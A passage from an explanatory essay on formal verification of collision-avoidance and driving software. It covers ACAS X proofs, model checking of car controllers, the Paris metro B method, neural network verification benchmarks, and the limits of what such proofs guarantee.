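The condition above contains the words "at every moment", which suits a proof but is awkward to evaluate billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that describes the region's boundary directly, as pieces of parabolas and straight lines. Quantifier elimination could in theory have derived this version from the first, but not in a reasonable time, so they derived it by hand from the geometry and used KeYmaera to check that the two versions agree. With pilot delay included, the safety proof took 1,835 steps and the proof of agreement 2,118, and each took three to four minutes of computer time. Most of the human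 effort went into simplifying the arithmetic.

### What the comparison found

The first comparison used the July 2014 version of the table and 4,461,600 head-on states. The table's advisory fell outside the proved region in 44,306 of them. No advisory would have been safe in 11,524 of these states, but a safe one was available in the other 32,782.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, extended the check to all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the next version. With a three-second pilot delay, 97.7 per cent of the points were "safe or unresolvable". That figure includes the states in which no advisory could meet the conditions, so it is not a safety score. The other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe but another advisory was.

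In one of them, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and is descending at the same rate. Without any advice, the ownship would pass about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table issues an advisory not to climb, so the pilot levels off while the intruder keeps descending. About 20 seconds later, if no further advice has arrived, the aircraft are 67 feet apart vertically and less than a foot apart horizontally. The researchers traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate.

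In another case, the table gives no advisory when an intruder is 150 feet away horizontally, 1,000 feet above the ownship, and descending at 3,000 feet a minute. If the ownship climbs for one second before ACAS X issues an advisory, even the strongest first advisory to descend comes too late.

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were less alarming than these, because ACAS X often gives mild advice first and strengthens it if the danger persists, whereas the proof assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory for ever. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues allowed for this in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) by proving a second kind of region, in which an advisory is "safeable" if a later one can still prevent the near collision. Checking the grid points took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations,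 between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, and in a further 11 to 14 billion states no advisory met the proved conditions.

The surviving counterexamples are more worrying because, in some of them, no later advisory can correct the first. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher and descending faster. The advisory in the table is for the ownship to maintain its descent. By the time a second advisory could take effect, seven seconds later, it is too late to climb, and even the steepest descent advisory that ACAS X can issue, 2,500 feet a minute, will not keep the ownship clear of the intruder. An initial advisory to climb would have kept the aircraft apart.

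The ACAS X developers had independently discovered another "do not climb" case of the same kind by simulation. The safe regions add a check of every grid point against a standard that does not depend on the table. Because the regions are formulas with adjustable parameters, the team can also apply them to a new version of the table without a new proof.

The table itself is still unverified. An advisory can have the highest score in the middle of a region without having it at any corner, so safe advice at the grid points does not guarantee safe advice between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test, not a verification. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or for coordination with another equipped aircraft. Some counterexamples may be harmless, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety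 but have not been shown to be necessary.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

The assumption that an intruder flies straight on is doubtful in an emergency, when its pilot may also be trying to get out of the way. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped it in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by modelling the encounter as a game. The earlier theorems required the property to hold for every choice that anyone in the model could make. In a game, the ownship makes some choices and the intruder makes others, and the theorem states that the ownship has a winning strategy, meaning that it can avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does.

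In the vertical version, the intruder may change its acceleration at any time, up to a limit *c*. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the ownship has to act without knowing what the intruder will do. The winning strategy is to accelerate at *a* + *c* in the advised direction. Even if the intruder accelerates at its limit in the same direction, the difference between their vertical speeds still changes at *a* or more. The old safe regions assumed this rate, so they still apply unchanged. Once the difference reaches the target, the ownship continues to accelerate at *c* to hold it.

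The new theorem requires a stronger response from the pilot. If *a* and *c* are both *g*/4, she has to accelerate at *g*/2, twice the minimum expected under ACAS X. The theorem guarantees only that a good enough response exists, whereas the older one covered every pilot who complied, however slowly. The new theorem also requires that the ownship can accelerate harder than the intruder.

The simplest game proof took 163 steps and 18 seconds to check. The version with follow-up advisories and an intruder that can climb or descend took 2,782 steps and 23 minutes. Cleaveland and colleagues also let the intruder manoeuvre horizontally, but only in the simpler model, where each advisory must be safe for ever. Their article proves the theorems but does not compare the new results with the table.

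### A lane change to the wrong side

A decision module in a car can be small enough for a model checker to search completely. The Lateral State Manager was part of driving software under development at the Swedish company Zenuity. When a strategic planner requests a lane change to the left or right, the manager tracks the manoeuvre and sends commands to a path planner, which calculates how to steer.

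An earlier study had already found a fault in the software that, under certain circumstances, let the car indicate right, check for traffic on the right, and then move left. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) tightened the requirement so that the car could change lanes only to the side indicated, and checked the new requirement in three ways.

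The researchers first translated the MATLAB code by hand into a finite-state machine for Supremica, a tool for analysing discrete control systems. The model, combined with the requirement, had 1,522,117 reachable states. Supremica found a violation in less than a second and printed the 43 events leading to it. The researchers then modelled the software in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may move from one state to the next. This model was 250 lines long, and the TLA+ model checker produced a trace of only five steps, because one step in the model can cover a whole function.

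The third attempt, in SPARK, was inconclusive. Selvaraj and colleagues rebuilt the module and added contracts, and the prover confirmed most of them but not the one that expressed the requirement. The tool's output did not show whether the code was wrong or the contracts were too weak. They concluded that they should have broken the requirement down into contracts before writing the code.

The useful result was a bug in the Lateral State Manager, not a proof that the module was correct. The search let the planner's request take any value in each cycle, so it did not depend on the planner producing sensible requests. But it covered only one requirement on one module. It excluded the path planner, the low-level controller and the sensing software, and the researchers doubt that the same formalisms would suit components with continuous motion or probabilistic behaviour.

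Selvaraj and colleagues found it harder to choose the right level of detail and state the property precisely than to learn the tools. Computing time was not a problem. The models were made by hand and had no link to the company's development tools, so if a programmer changes the MATLAB code, somebody has to update the models to match. Until then, the result applies only to the old code.

### Two failures at once

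*Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes a model that was too large to search completely. The model represented a controller for a car whose driver may stop watching the road but must take over when asked. Schmid worked at BMW. Until the driver takes over, the car must keep braking and steering even if parts of it fail. It therefore has a primary control system, a backup, and arbitration logic that selects normal operation or one of three fallback modes.

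The logic had to select the prescribed mode within a set time after any single failure or any pair of failures. The team modelled 42 failure states, covering control units, communication links and power supplies, which gave 42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 cases. The functional specification did not fully define a pair of failures, so the team decided that the order of the failures mattered, that overlap between them did not, and that each failure would occur only once per run. Whoever programmed the logic would also have had to settle these points, perhaps without noticing.

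The finished model had about 1,500 lines and 38 properties in temporal logic. NuSMV, the model checker, ran out of memory on some combinations and ran for hours on others. Properties that referred to the past, such as "fallback mode A has been active at some point", were very slow to check, so the team added variables that recorded these events as they happened. The decisive change was to use bounded model checking with a limit of 70 steps, which allowed all 1,806 cases to finish in about 30 hours on 40 processor cores.

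Each step represents 10 milliseconds, so the search covers the first 0.7 seconds after the system is switched on, including 0.15 seconds of start-up. The team argues that a longer run would add little because the controller settles soon after each change of mode. This is plausible, but they did not prove it, and they concede that the limit may make their results unsound.

Another weakness is that all the control units in the model act at the same instant, while in the car they take turns. NuSMV had an older option for modelling turn-taking, but it allowed a unit to pause for any length of time and produced many false alarms. Verification could therefore have missed a fault that depends on the order in which the units act.

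Fritzsch and colleagues describe no design fault in the arbitration logic. That is harder to interpret than the bug at Zenuity, because an engineer can replay a counterexample on the real software to see whether it happens there, while a check that finds no fault is only as reliable as the model and time limit it used.

### Driverless trains in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 without drivers. Its supplier, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method, in which developers write proofs alongside the program from the start. They first write an abstract description of the software, with its variables, operations and an invariant that every operation must preserve. They then replace it with successively more detailed versions, proving that each does only what the previous one allows. The last version is simple enough for a tool to translate into Ada,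 so the running program comes from the proved text without the hand translation that Zenuity's models required.

Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, later reported that the project's roughly 115,000 lines of B produced 86,000 lines of Ada and some 27,800 statements to prove. The tools proved about 92 per cent of these statements automatically, and proving the rest took roughly seven person-months, not counting the work of writing the models. The developers did not unit-test the proved software. In 1999 they reported that neither the later tests nor the first months of service had revealed a bug in it.

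The method deserves much of the credit, but the railway also made the problem easier. A train cannot swerve, and a single number gives its position on a line. Signalling divides the track into a finite list of sections, so an engineer can state requirements such as "no two trains in the same section" exactly. Line 14 runs underground behind platform doors, so its software does not need to model pedestrians stepping into a train's path. The same operator runs all the trains on the line. If it is unclear whether a train can proceed safely, the train can stop, whereas an airliner in flight cannot.

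Much of the metro's environment model holds because of how the track is built. Jeannin and colleagues could only assume that the intruder would fly straight, but a metro builder can use walls and doors to make a similar assumption true. The usual assumptions about brakes and sensors remain, and engineers have to support them with other evidence.

### Components or whole systems?

Even on line 14, the proof covered only the safety-critical software, not the whole railway. Proofs for road vehicles are narrower, and even the 2025 proof by Prebet and colleagues covers only one car's acceleration in a single lane.

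To cover a complete driverless taxi, engineers would have to link many such proofs. A theorem about lane changes depends on a guarantee that the path planner carries out the manager's commands, and a theorem about the path planner depends on a guarantee about the positions of nearby cars. The perception software has to provide that last guarantee, but it usually learns its task from examples and has no short rule like the braking condition for a prover to work on.

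## Can a controller learned from data be proved safe?

A neural network is a short program that uses a great many stored numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the outputs to the next layer. A training algorithm sets the weights so that the network reproduces examples or earns a high score in a simulator. No programmer decides what any one weight is for, which makes it hard to apply the methods that work on ordinary code. The engineers who proved the Paris metro software could state what each operation had to preserve. A unit in the middle of a network usually has no comparable property to write in a contract, so a prover can't divide the program into parts with separate purposes.

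Searching every path through the program does not work well either. The most common activation function in these networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, *z*) for an input *z*. Each ReLU acts as a branch, so a network with 30 of them has up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of branches. When Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues ran a bounded model checker on the C++ code of a cruise controller of that size, the checker reached its one-hour limit without an answer (*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, 2025).

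### Splitting and bounding

Verifiers for neural networks use the fact that a ReLU is linear in each of its two cases. If its input *z* is negative, the unit is off and outputs 0. Otherwise it is on and outputs *z*.

Take a cruise controller with two units. Its input *x* is the gap to the car in front minus the desired gap, in metres, and lies between −6 and 6. Its output *a* is an acceleration in metres per second squared:

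*h*₁ = max(0, *x* + 2)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 2)

*a* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 2

The specification is that *a* never exceeds 2. There are four combinations:

- both units off, which requires *x* ≤ −2: *a* = −2
- first on and second off, −2 ≤ *x* ≤ 2: *a* = *x*
- both on, *x* ≥ 2: *a* = (*x* + 2) − (*x* − 2) − 2 = 2
- first off and second on: impossible, because *x* would have to be both below −2 and above 2

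The largest value is 2, so the property holds for every *x* in the range. Suppose the specification also requires the car to brake at 1.5 or harder whenever the gap is at least a metre too short. When only the first unit is on, *a* = *x*, so at *x* = −1 the car brakes at only 1. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network on that input.

The number of combinations can double with every unit, so verifiers try to bound the output first and split only where the bound is too loose. The crudest bound treats the units separately. *h*₁ is at most 8 and *h*₂ is at least 0, so *a* is at most 6. This is far too high, because no single *x* gives both values. A better bound keeps *x* in the formulas. For *x* between −6 and 6, *h*₁ is at most (2/3)(*x* + 6), the straight line joining its end values, and *h*₂ is at least α(*x* − 2) for any α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 2/3 cancels the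 *x* terms and gives *a* ≤ 10/3.

That is still above 2, so the verifier splits the first unit. If the unit is off, then *x* ≤ −2, the second unit is also off, and *a* = −2. If it is on, *h*₁ is exactly *x* + 2, and choosing α = 1 gives *a* ≤ (*x* + 2) − (*x* − 2) − 2 = 2. The proof split only the first unit. In a network with hundreds of units, a single good bound can remove the need to check an enormous number of on/off combinations.

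### ACAS Xu, from days to two minutes

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, which gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft and is related to the airliner system ACAS X. It uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Five inputs describe the two aircraft in an encounter, and five outputs score the possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each ReLU unit can be active or inactive, so a network has in principle 2³⁰⁰ combinations of unit states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

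In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied a tool called Reluplex to these networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method for solving linear inequalities. It first allows a unit's output to differ from the value its input should produce, then corrects these mismatches one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only when the corrections keep failing. The team wrote ten properties, one of which was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. They checked four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which gives 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

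The same 186 problems are now a routine part of an annual competition, which allows 116 seconds for each. The latest results, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), cover 3,373 main-track problems from 24 benchmarks. The previous year's track had 16 benchmarks, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds like those above with splitting and runs on graphics processors, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

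That percentage partly reflects the choice of problems. The largest network had 138 million weights, but the ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 each, and the networks in the harder benchmarks were often shrunk before the benchmarks were proposed. Those in the vision transformer benchmark, for example, were cut to two or three layers.

The verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place, 58 from another, and 955 from a newcomer whose developer had introduced a bug at the last minute. The winner had one and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with an AI programming assistant. These counts can miss errors, because a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers built the problem with a known answer.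 A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output its proof, so that a separate checker can confirm it.

Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many verifiers model the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds them, and its outputs can differ slightly between machines. If the exact network satisfies a property only narrowly, the proof may not hold for the network in the aircraft.

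### From one decision to a whole journey

Even correct answers to all 186 problems would not show that ACAS Xu prevents collisions, because each property concerns a single decision and a collision results from many decisions and how the aircraft respond. Suppose a network advises a left turn when the intruder is slightly to the left and a right turn when it is slightly to the right. Each turn swings the intruder to the other side of the nose, so the advice keeps reversing and the aircraft flies on towards the intruder. The network still satisfies the property because it never outputs "clear of conflict".

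Safety depends on the behaviour of the closed loop, in which the network's output moves the vehicle and the vehicle's new state becomes the network's next input. Small errors can grow in this loop. A car that brakes slightly late ends up closer to the one in front than it ever was in training, and the network's next output is less reliable at that unfamiliar distance.

The analysis also accumulates error of its own. Suppose a lane-keeping controller halves the car's offset from the lane centre in every cycle. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.5 metres after one cycle and within a millimetre after ten. A crude reachability tool computes that the correction is at most 0.5 metres either way, but does not record which correction goes with which offset. It must therefore allow for a car that is 1 metre to the left and moves another half metre left. Its range grows to 1.5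 metres after one cycle and to nearly 58 metres after ten. Better tools, such as CORA and NNV, track shapes that preserve much of the link between offset and correction. They still start each step from the previous step's over-approximation, so long journeys remain difficult to analyse.

An invariant avoids this, as it did in the braking proof. Engineers need to check only that, from every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action leads in one cycle to another state that satisfies it. This turns closed-loop safety into a property of the network alone, which a network verifier can check, but the property has to come from a proof about the vehicle's motion. Some researchers train a second network to represent the invariant and then verify that network over the whole state space. The competition's examples of this have only two to six state variables.

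### The highway study

Prebet and colleagues used an invariant in their 2025 study of a highway driving problem that the organisers of the ABZ conference on formal methods set as a common challenge. They first proved their control envelope safe, which left the question of whether a network trained in highway-env, the simulator supplied with the challenge, stays inside it.

The network reads the positions and speeds of up to five cars and scores three actions: brake, hold the current speed, or accelerate. The researchers derived a condition on the network from the safety proof. In every state within the invariant, the network's highest-scoring action must lie in the envelope. The condition contains squared speeds because braking distance depends on the square of speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The researchers therefore used NCubeV, their own verifier, which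 handles polynomials.

Before verifying anything, the researchers found that "brake" meant different things in the specification and in the simulator. In the specification it always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's configuration for the supplied networks it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then brings the car to that target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. The proof did not cover such a car, so they trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly.

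NCubeV found 14,917 regions of states in which the new network left the envelope. The researchers ran the simulator from states in those regions and produced 538 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic, all of which braking could have prevented. When they made the car in front brake hard, they got 3,593 crashes. These failures are largely due to the simulator. The other cars follow a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model and rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond when the car in front does. The simulated brakes also always delivered full force, while the specification allowed for weaker ones.

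For a second attempt, they used a smaller network with two layers of 16 units. They started 80 per cent of training runs inside the invariant and gave cars a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control cycle. They also simplified the task by assuming that the brakes always deliver full force.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
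| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from them in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from them behind a braking car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The columns are not quite comparable, because the second verification covered up to five cars and the first only two, but the second column is still remarkable. By the rule *n* ≈ 3/*p*, a thousand clean runs are good evidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar runs end in a crash. They are weak evidence about starting states that the test procedure seldom picks, which the verifier also checked.

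In a few of the cases, 181 in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. The simulator moves cars in short steps. When the researchers shortened the steps, the emergency-stop crashes disappeared, but the network's own action still caused a crash in almost all the same cases. The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the range that the specification allows.

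The theorem about the envelope is still valid, but neither network satisfies its condition. When the researchers added a simple program that overrides actions outside the envelope, the first network had no crashes in the runs behind a braking car. They treated the written specification as correct and the simulator as faulty, but acknowledge that in another project the mistake could be in the model.

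### Driving controllers as code

Prebet and colleagues checked networks as mathematical functions. In the study that began with the one-hour timeout, Nenchev, then at BMW, and colleagues checked controllers as C++ programs, including the code that loads and runs a network. They call their method CoCoSaFe.

They divide driving into two subsystems, a cruise controller that sets acceleration and a lane-keeping controller that steers. The two affect each other, because a car can take a bend only up to a certain speed. With *g* for gravity, μ for tyre grip and κ for the curvature of the path, the limit is

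*v* ≤ √(*g*μ/κ)

The paper sets the friction coefficient μ at 0.8, which allows about 130 kilometres an hour on a bend with a radius of 167 metres, but only 26 on its sharpest bend, which has a radius of under 7 metres. Because the safe speed depends on the curvature, the two controllers are linked by contracts. The cruise controller assumes that curvature stays within limits that the lane keeper guarantees, and the lane keeper assumes that speed stays within limits that the cruise controller guarantees. An engineer can then verify each controller separately.

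The researchers computed invariant sets for each subsystem, ten for different curvatures and thirteen for different speeds. Each set is a many-sided region described by up to 546 linear inequalities, and the slowest took six minutes to compute. The model checker then checks that the program's output keeps the next state in the set, for every state in the set and every permitted movement of the road and the car in front. It only needs to check one step of 0.2 seconds, whereas in earlier work it followed the car for many steps, which takes exponentially longer as the number of steps grows.

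The team tried seven controllers of types common in industry. Two passed, in 6.1 and 7.8 minutes. Both were model-predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead using the same model and limits as the verification, so their success isn't surprising. The other five failed as first configured, though one of the lane keepers passed after the researchers doubled a tuning parameter. One of the failures was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula highway-env uses to move the other cars.

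The neural controller was among the failures. Because the model checker could not handle it whole, the researchers split the job into three:

- They ran the model checker on the complete program for two individual states.
- They replaced the network with a dummy of three units and checked the code around it for errors such as bad memory accesses.
- They gave the real network, without the code, to a network verifier called Marabou.

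Marabou found a counterexample in about a minute, and the whole process took 21.4 minutes. In the counterexample, the car in front brakes when the gap is already short, and the network brakes at almost full force but not quite hard enough.

"Failed" here means that the car left the invariant set, not that it hit anything. The sets keep the car at least 5 metres and 0.8 seconds behind the one in front. The model assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared, while the controlled car can brake at 4. A real car can brake much harder than 2 in an emergency, so even the two successful controllers have no guarantee when the car in front brakes that hard, which is the case that caused most of the crashes in the highway study. The three-part check also covers the real network and its code together in at most two states, so it could miss an error that appears only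 with the full-sized network in some other state.

### No definition of a pedestrian

CoCoSaFe assumes perfect perception, and the highway network reads exact positions and speeds. Their specifications can therefore use physical quantities. In a driverless taxi, another network usually estimates these quantities from an image.

Even a small colour image, such as the 52-by-52-pixel ones in the competition's object-detection benchmark, consists of 8,112 numbers. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, someone would have to define which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian, including pedestrians in raincoats, behind pushchairs and half hidden by a van. Nobody can write such a definition, so there is no specification to verify the network against.

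Researchers have therefore looked for properties they can state. The most common is local robustness. To prove it, they take an image with a known label and show that the network still gives that label if every pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark uses three images per network. Larger studies report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove robustness. For one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ordinary accuracy was 84 per cent and certified accuracy 66 per cent, with ε at 2/255 of the brightness range. Another network, trained to resist larger changes (ε = 8/255), made many more ordinary mistakes. Its ordinary accuracy was 57 per cent and its certified accuracy 35 per cent.

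These changes are tiny compared with those on a street, where a shadow or a turn of the head alters many pixels by far more than 8/255. One benchmark moves the camera instead of changing pixels independently, but by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. More fundamentally, local robustness covers only images very close to ones that somebody has already labelled, and an image of the next pedestrian will not be close enough to any of them.

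Replacing the camera with a second network makes it possible to state a more meaningful property. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the verifier checks that the distance estimated from the picture is close to the one requested. The specification is now in metres, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. It is still an empirical question whether these resemble what a camera would record in rain.

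Engineers can also leave the network unproved and write a contract that limits its errors. If perception overstates a distance by at most 2 metres, the braking controller from the earlier proof can require 38 metres instead of 36 before it accelerates when travelling at 20 metres per second. Nenchev and colleagues note that a model can incorporate some kinds of imperfect sensing. The controller's proof is then sound, but someone has to establish the contract from data. Showing that a network misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million would take about three million independent encounters without a miss, and successive frames of the same pedestrian are not independent. An error limit in metres also doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian entirely, because the controller receives no distance to correct.

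A third possibility is to have the learned software supply evidence that simpler code can check. To report that the road is clear for 40 metres, for example, it would have to submit laser readings that hit the road surface at close intervals over that distance. A short conventional program could check the spacing and height of these points, and engineers could prove that program correct. The check needs no definition of a pedestrian, because anything solid in the lane would block the beams. However, it depends on the laser being accurate. A wet road may also reflect the beams away, so the evidence could be missing and the taxi would brake for an empty lane. The check covers only what is in the lane now, so it would not detect a person about to step out from between two parked vans.

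## What does a proof leave out?

The braking proof is a good test of whether proving software safe in every state also makes it safe in situations its developers didn't foresee. The proof is simple enough for anyone to check by hand.

The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 36.0 metres from a stationary obstacle. Its software assumes that the brakes will deliver 6 metres per second squared, so the rule allows one more cycle of acceleration. But the road is wet and the tyres are worn, and the brakes deliver only 3. A tenth of a second later, the car has covered 2 metres, is travelling at 20.2 metres per second and needs another 68 metres to stop. The total is 70 metres, compared with the 36 allowed for in the proof. The car hits the obstacle at 14.3 metres per second, or 32 miles an hour.

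Every step of the proof is correct. The theorem holds for every positive *b*, including 3, and with *b* = 3 the same rule would have made the car start braking 70 metres away. An engineer set *b* to 6 in the program, perhaps after measurements on a better road, and the prover could not check that value.

Always using 3 would be safer, but the car would keep 70 metres clear even on dry roads. On ice, where a car may manage only 1, the rule requires 206 metres. A single guarantee for every surface would therefore make the car of little use on most of them.

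### Four gaps

In the wet-road example, the environment model is wrong. A proof can also fail to protect anyone if the specification is wrong or incomplete, the program differs from the model, or a tool or piece of hardware is faulty.

A wrong number in an environment model is easier to fix, once noticed, than a missing element. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone that must land where it is if it loses its radio connection, and might land on a delivery robot. The model leaves the probability of losing the connection as a parameter, because concrete buildings weaken the signal and make a loss more likely in a city than in a suburb. As testing produces better estimates, engineers can rerun the analysis without rebuilding the model.

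The braking theorem has the same advantage, but it has no parameter for a mattress that falls off a lorry ten metres ahead. In the model, the distance to the obstacle shrinks only as the car moves, so it can't suddenly drop from a hundred metres to ten, whatever values the engineers choose.

The specification *d* ≥ 0 concerns only one obstacle in front of the car, so a car that brakes sharply and is hit from behind by a bus has still met it. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, ask whether a valet-parking robot would discover a child left in the car, or a dog underneath it. A proof that the robot avoids collisions with obstacles ahead could leave both questions unanswered.

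A program can differ from its model even when the programmer has copied every formula correctly. The braking rule assumes a new decision at least every tenth of a second. If the processor is busy and takes a quarter of a second, a car 36.0 metres from the obstacle accelerates for two and a half times as long as the rule allowed for, and hits the obstacle at 7 metres per second even though its brakes work properly. Generating the program from the proved model, as the developers of the Paris metro software did, prevents copying errors, but somebody still has to show that the processor is fast enough.

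Faults in tools and hardware can undermine an otherwise complete result. A prover may accept a false proof, as some neural-network verifiers did in competition, and a compiler may mistranslate a correct program. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by compromising the hardware. In one well-known attack, a program reads the same row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. This violates the assumption, made in proofs about programs, that a stored number stays the same until the program changes it.

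More proof can narrow some of these gaps. A verified compiler links the running program to the source code that engineers verified, and a small independent checker can confirm the output of a large, unreliable prover. Dalrymple and colleagues put such a checker at a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to read. But no proof can establish what the brakes will do on a particular wet street, which takes measurement, or whether avoiding the obstacle ahead was the right requirement, which takes judgement.

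### The argument about program verification

Computer scientists and philosophers have disputed for almost fifty years how much these gaps matter. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process. They read it, explain it to colleagues, find shorter versions and use the theorem elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. The three thought nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because such proofs are long and dull and the program soon changes.

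Proof checkers have resolved much of this objection. No one needs to read every step of the ACAS X proofs, because a computer can check them in minutes. But a checker would accept the empty theorems described earlier. People have to find those by reading the model and the specification, so De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that scrutiny by colleagues matters, though colleagues now have much less text to read.

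Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a program deals with the world through a model, and that a proof of correctness compares the program with a specification written in terms of that model. The proof does not show that the model fits the world, so the software at Thule could have met its specification and still reported the moon as a missile attack.

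The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a mathematical object, but that a running program is a physical process, and people learn about physical processes from experience. On this view, nobody can prove that a running program will behave correctly. The following year, ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that he had misrepresented the aims of their field.

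Fetzer was right about certainty, but his argument applies equally to bridges. A structural calculation can't guarantee that the steel is as strong as the engineer assumed, but engineers still do the calculation and test the steel separately. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit a deeper theoretical understanding with bringing the rate below 0.4 per cent a decade. Engineers learned from the theory which loads and strengths they had to know, although it never proved anything about a particular bridge.

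### A list of conditions that never ends

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, explained why a complete environment model is out of reach. *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply, and people will still think of new ones. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. For the braking car, the conditions might include dry asphalt, sound tyres and enough brake fluid, but also no diesel spills, no wet leaves and no trailer hitched to the back.

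McCarthy's remedy was a form of reasoning in which the reasoner assumes there are no obstacles beyond the known ones, and withdraws the conclusion if another turns up. A mathematical theorem, by contrast, stays true whatever anyone learns later. Discovering a diesel spill shows only that the theorem doesn't apply.

Engineers can partly avoid this problem by making an assumption about the effect and leaving out the causes. The braking proof doesn't mention tyres or diesel. It assumes that the car can slow by at least *b*, which excludes weaker braking whatever the cause, including causes nobody has thought of. With *b* = 3, the theorem covers any surface on which the car can slow by at least 3, whether or not anyone has listed it. So a proof does cover some unforeseen situations, as well as infinitely many speeds and distances. The condition is also short enough for people to debate, and engineers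 can measure braking on a test track or have the car check it while driving.

One could treat the mattress the same way, by assuming that nothing ever appears inside the car's stopping distance. The theorem would then be true, but it would exclude exactly the accidents people worry about. An assumption about effects is useful only if someone can make it true, or at least find out in time that it is false.

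### Proving that the car is not to blame

Another response is to claim less. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher and colleagues prove things only about the software's choices, so their result does not depend on a detailed model of the world. After an accident, investigators could tell whether the program chose an option it had classed as dangerous or had the wrong information. The car with worn tyres would be a case of wrong information, and the proof would not prevent it from hitting someone.

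Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) extends the idea of blame to whole manoeuvres. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from the fact that no car can guarantee to avoid every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it close in, and it can rule out that situation only by staying off the road. RSS therefore formalises the legal duty of care, under which a driver must be careful but may assume that other people's mistakes stay within reasonable limits.

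The simplest rule concerns a car following another in a single lane. The follower's speed is *v* and the leader's is *u*. The leader may suddenly brake at up to *c*. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *A* in the meantime, and then brakes at *b* or more. The safe gap is

*d* = *v*ρ + *A*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *A*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

or zero, if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. When the leader is stationary, *u* = 0 and the last term vanishes. What remains is the braking proof's rule for accelerating, with ρ in place of *e*.

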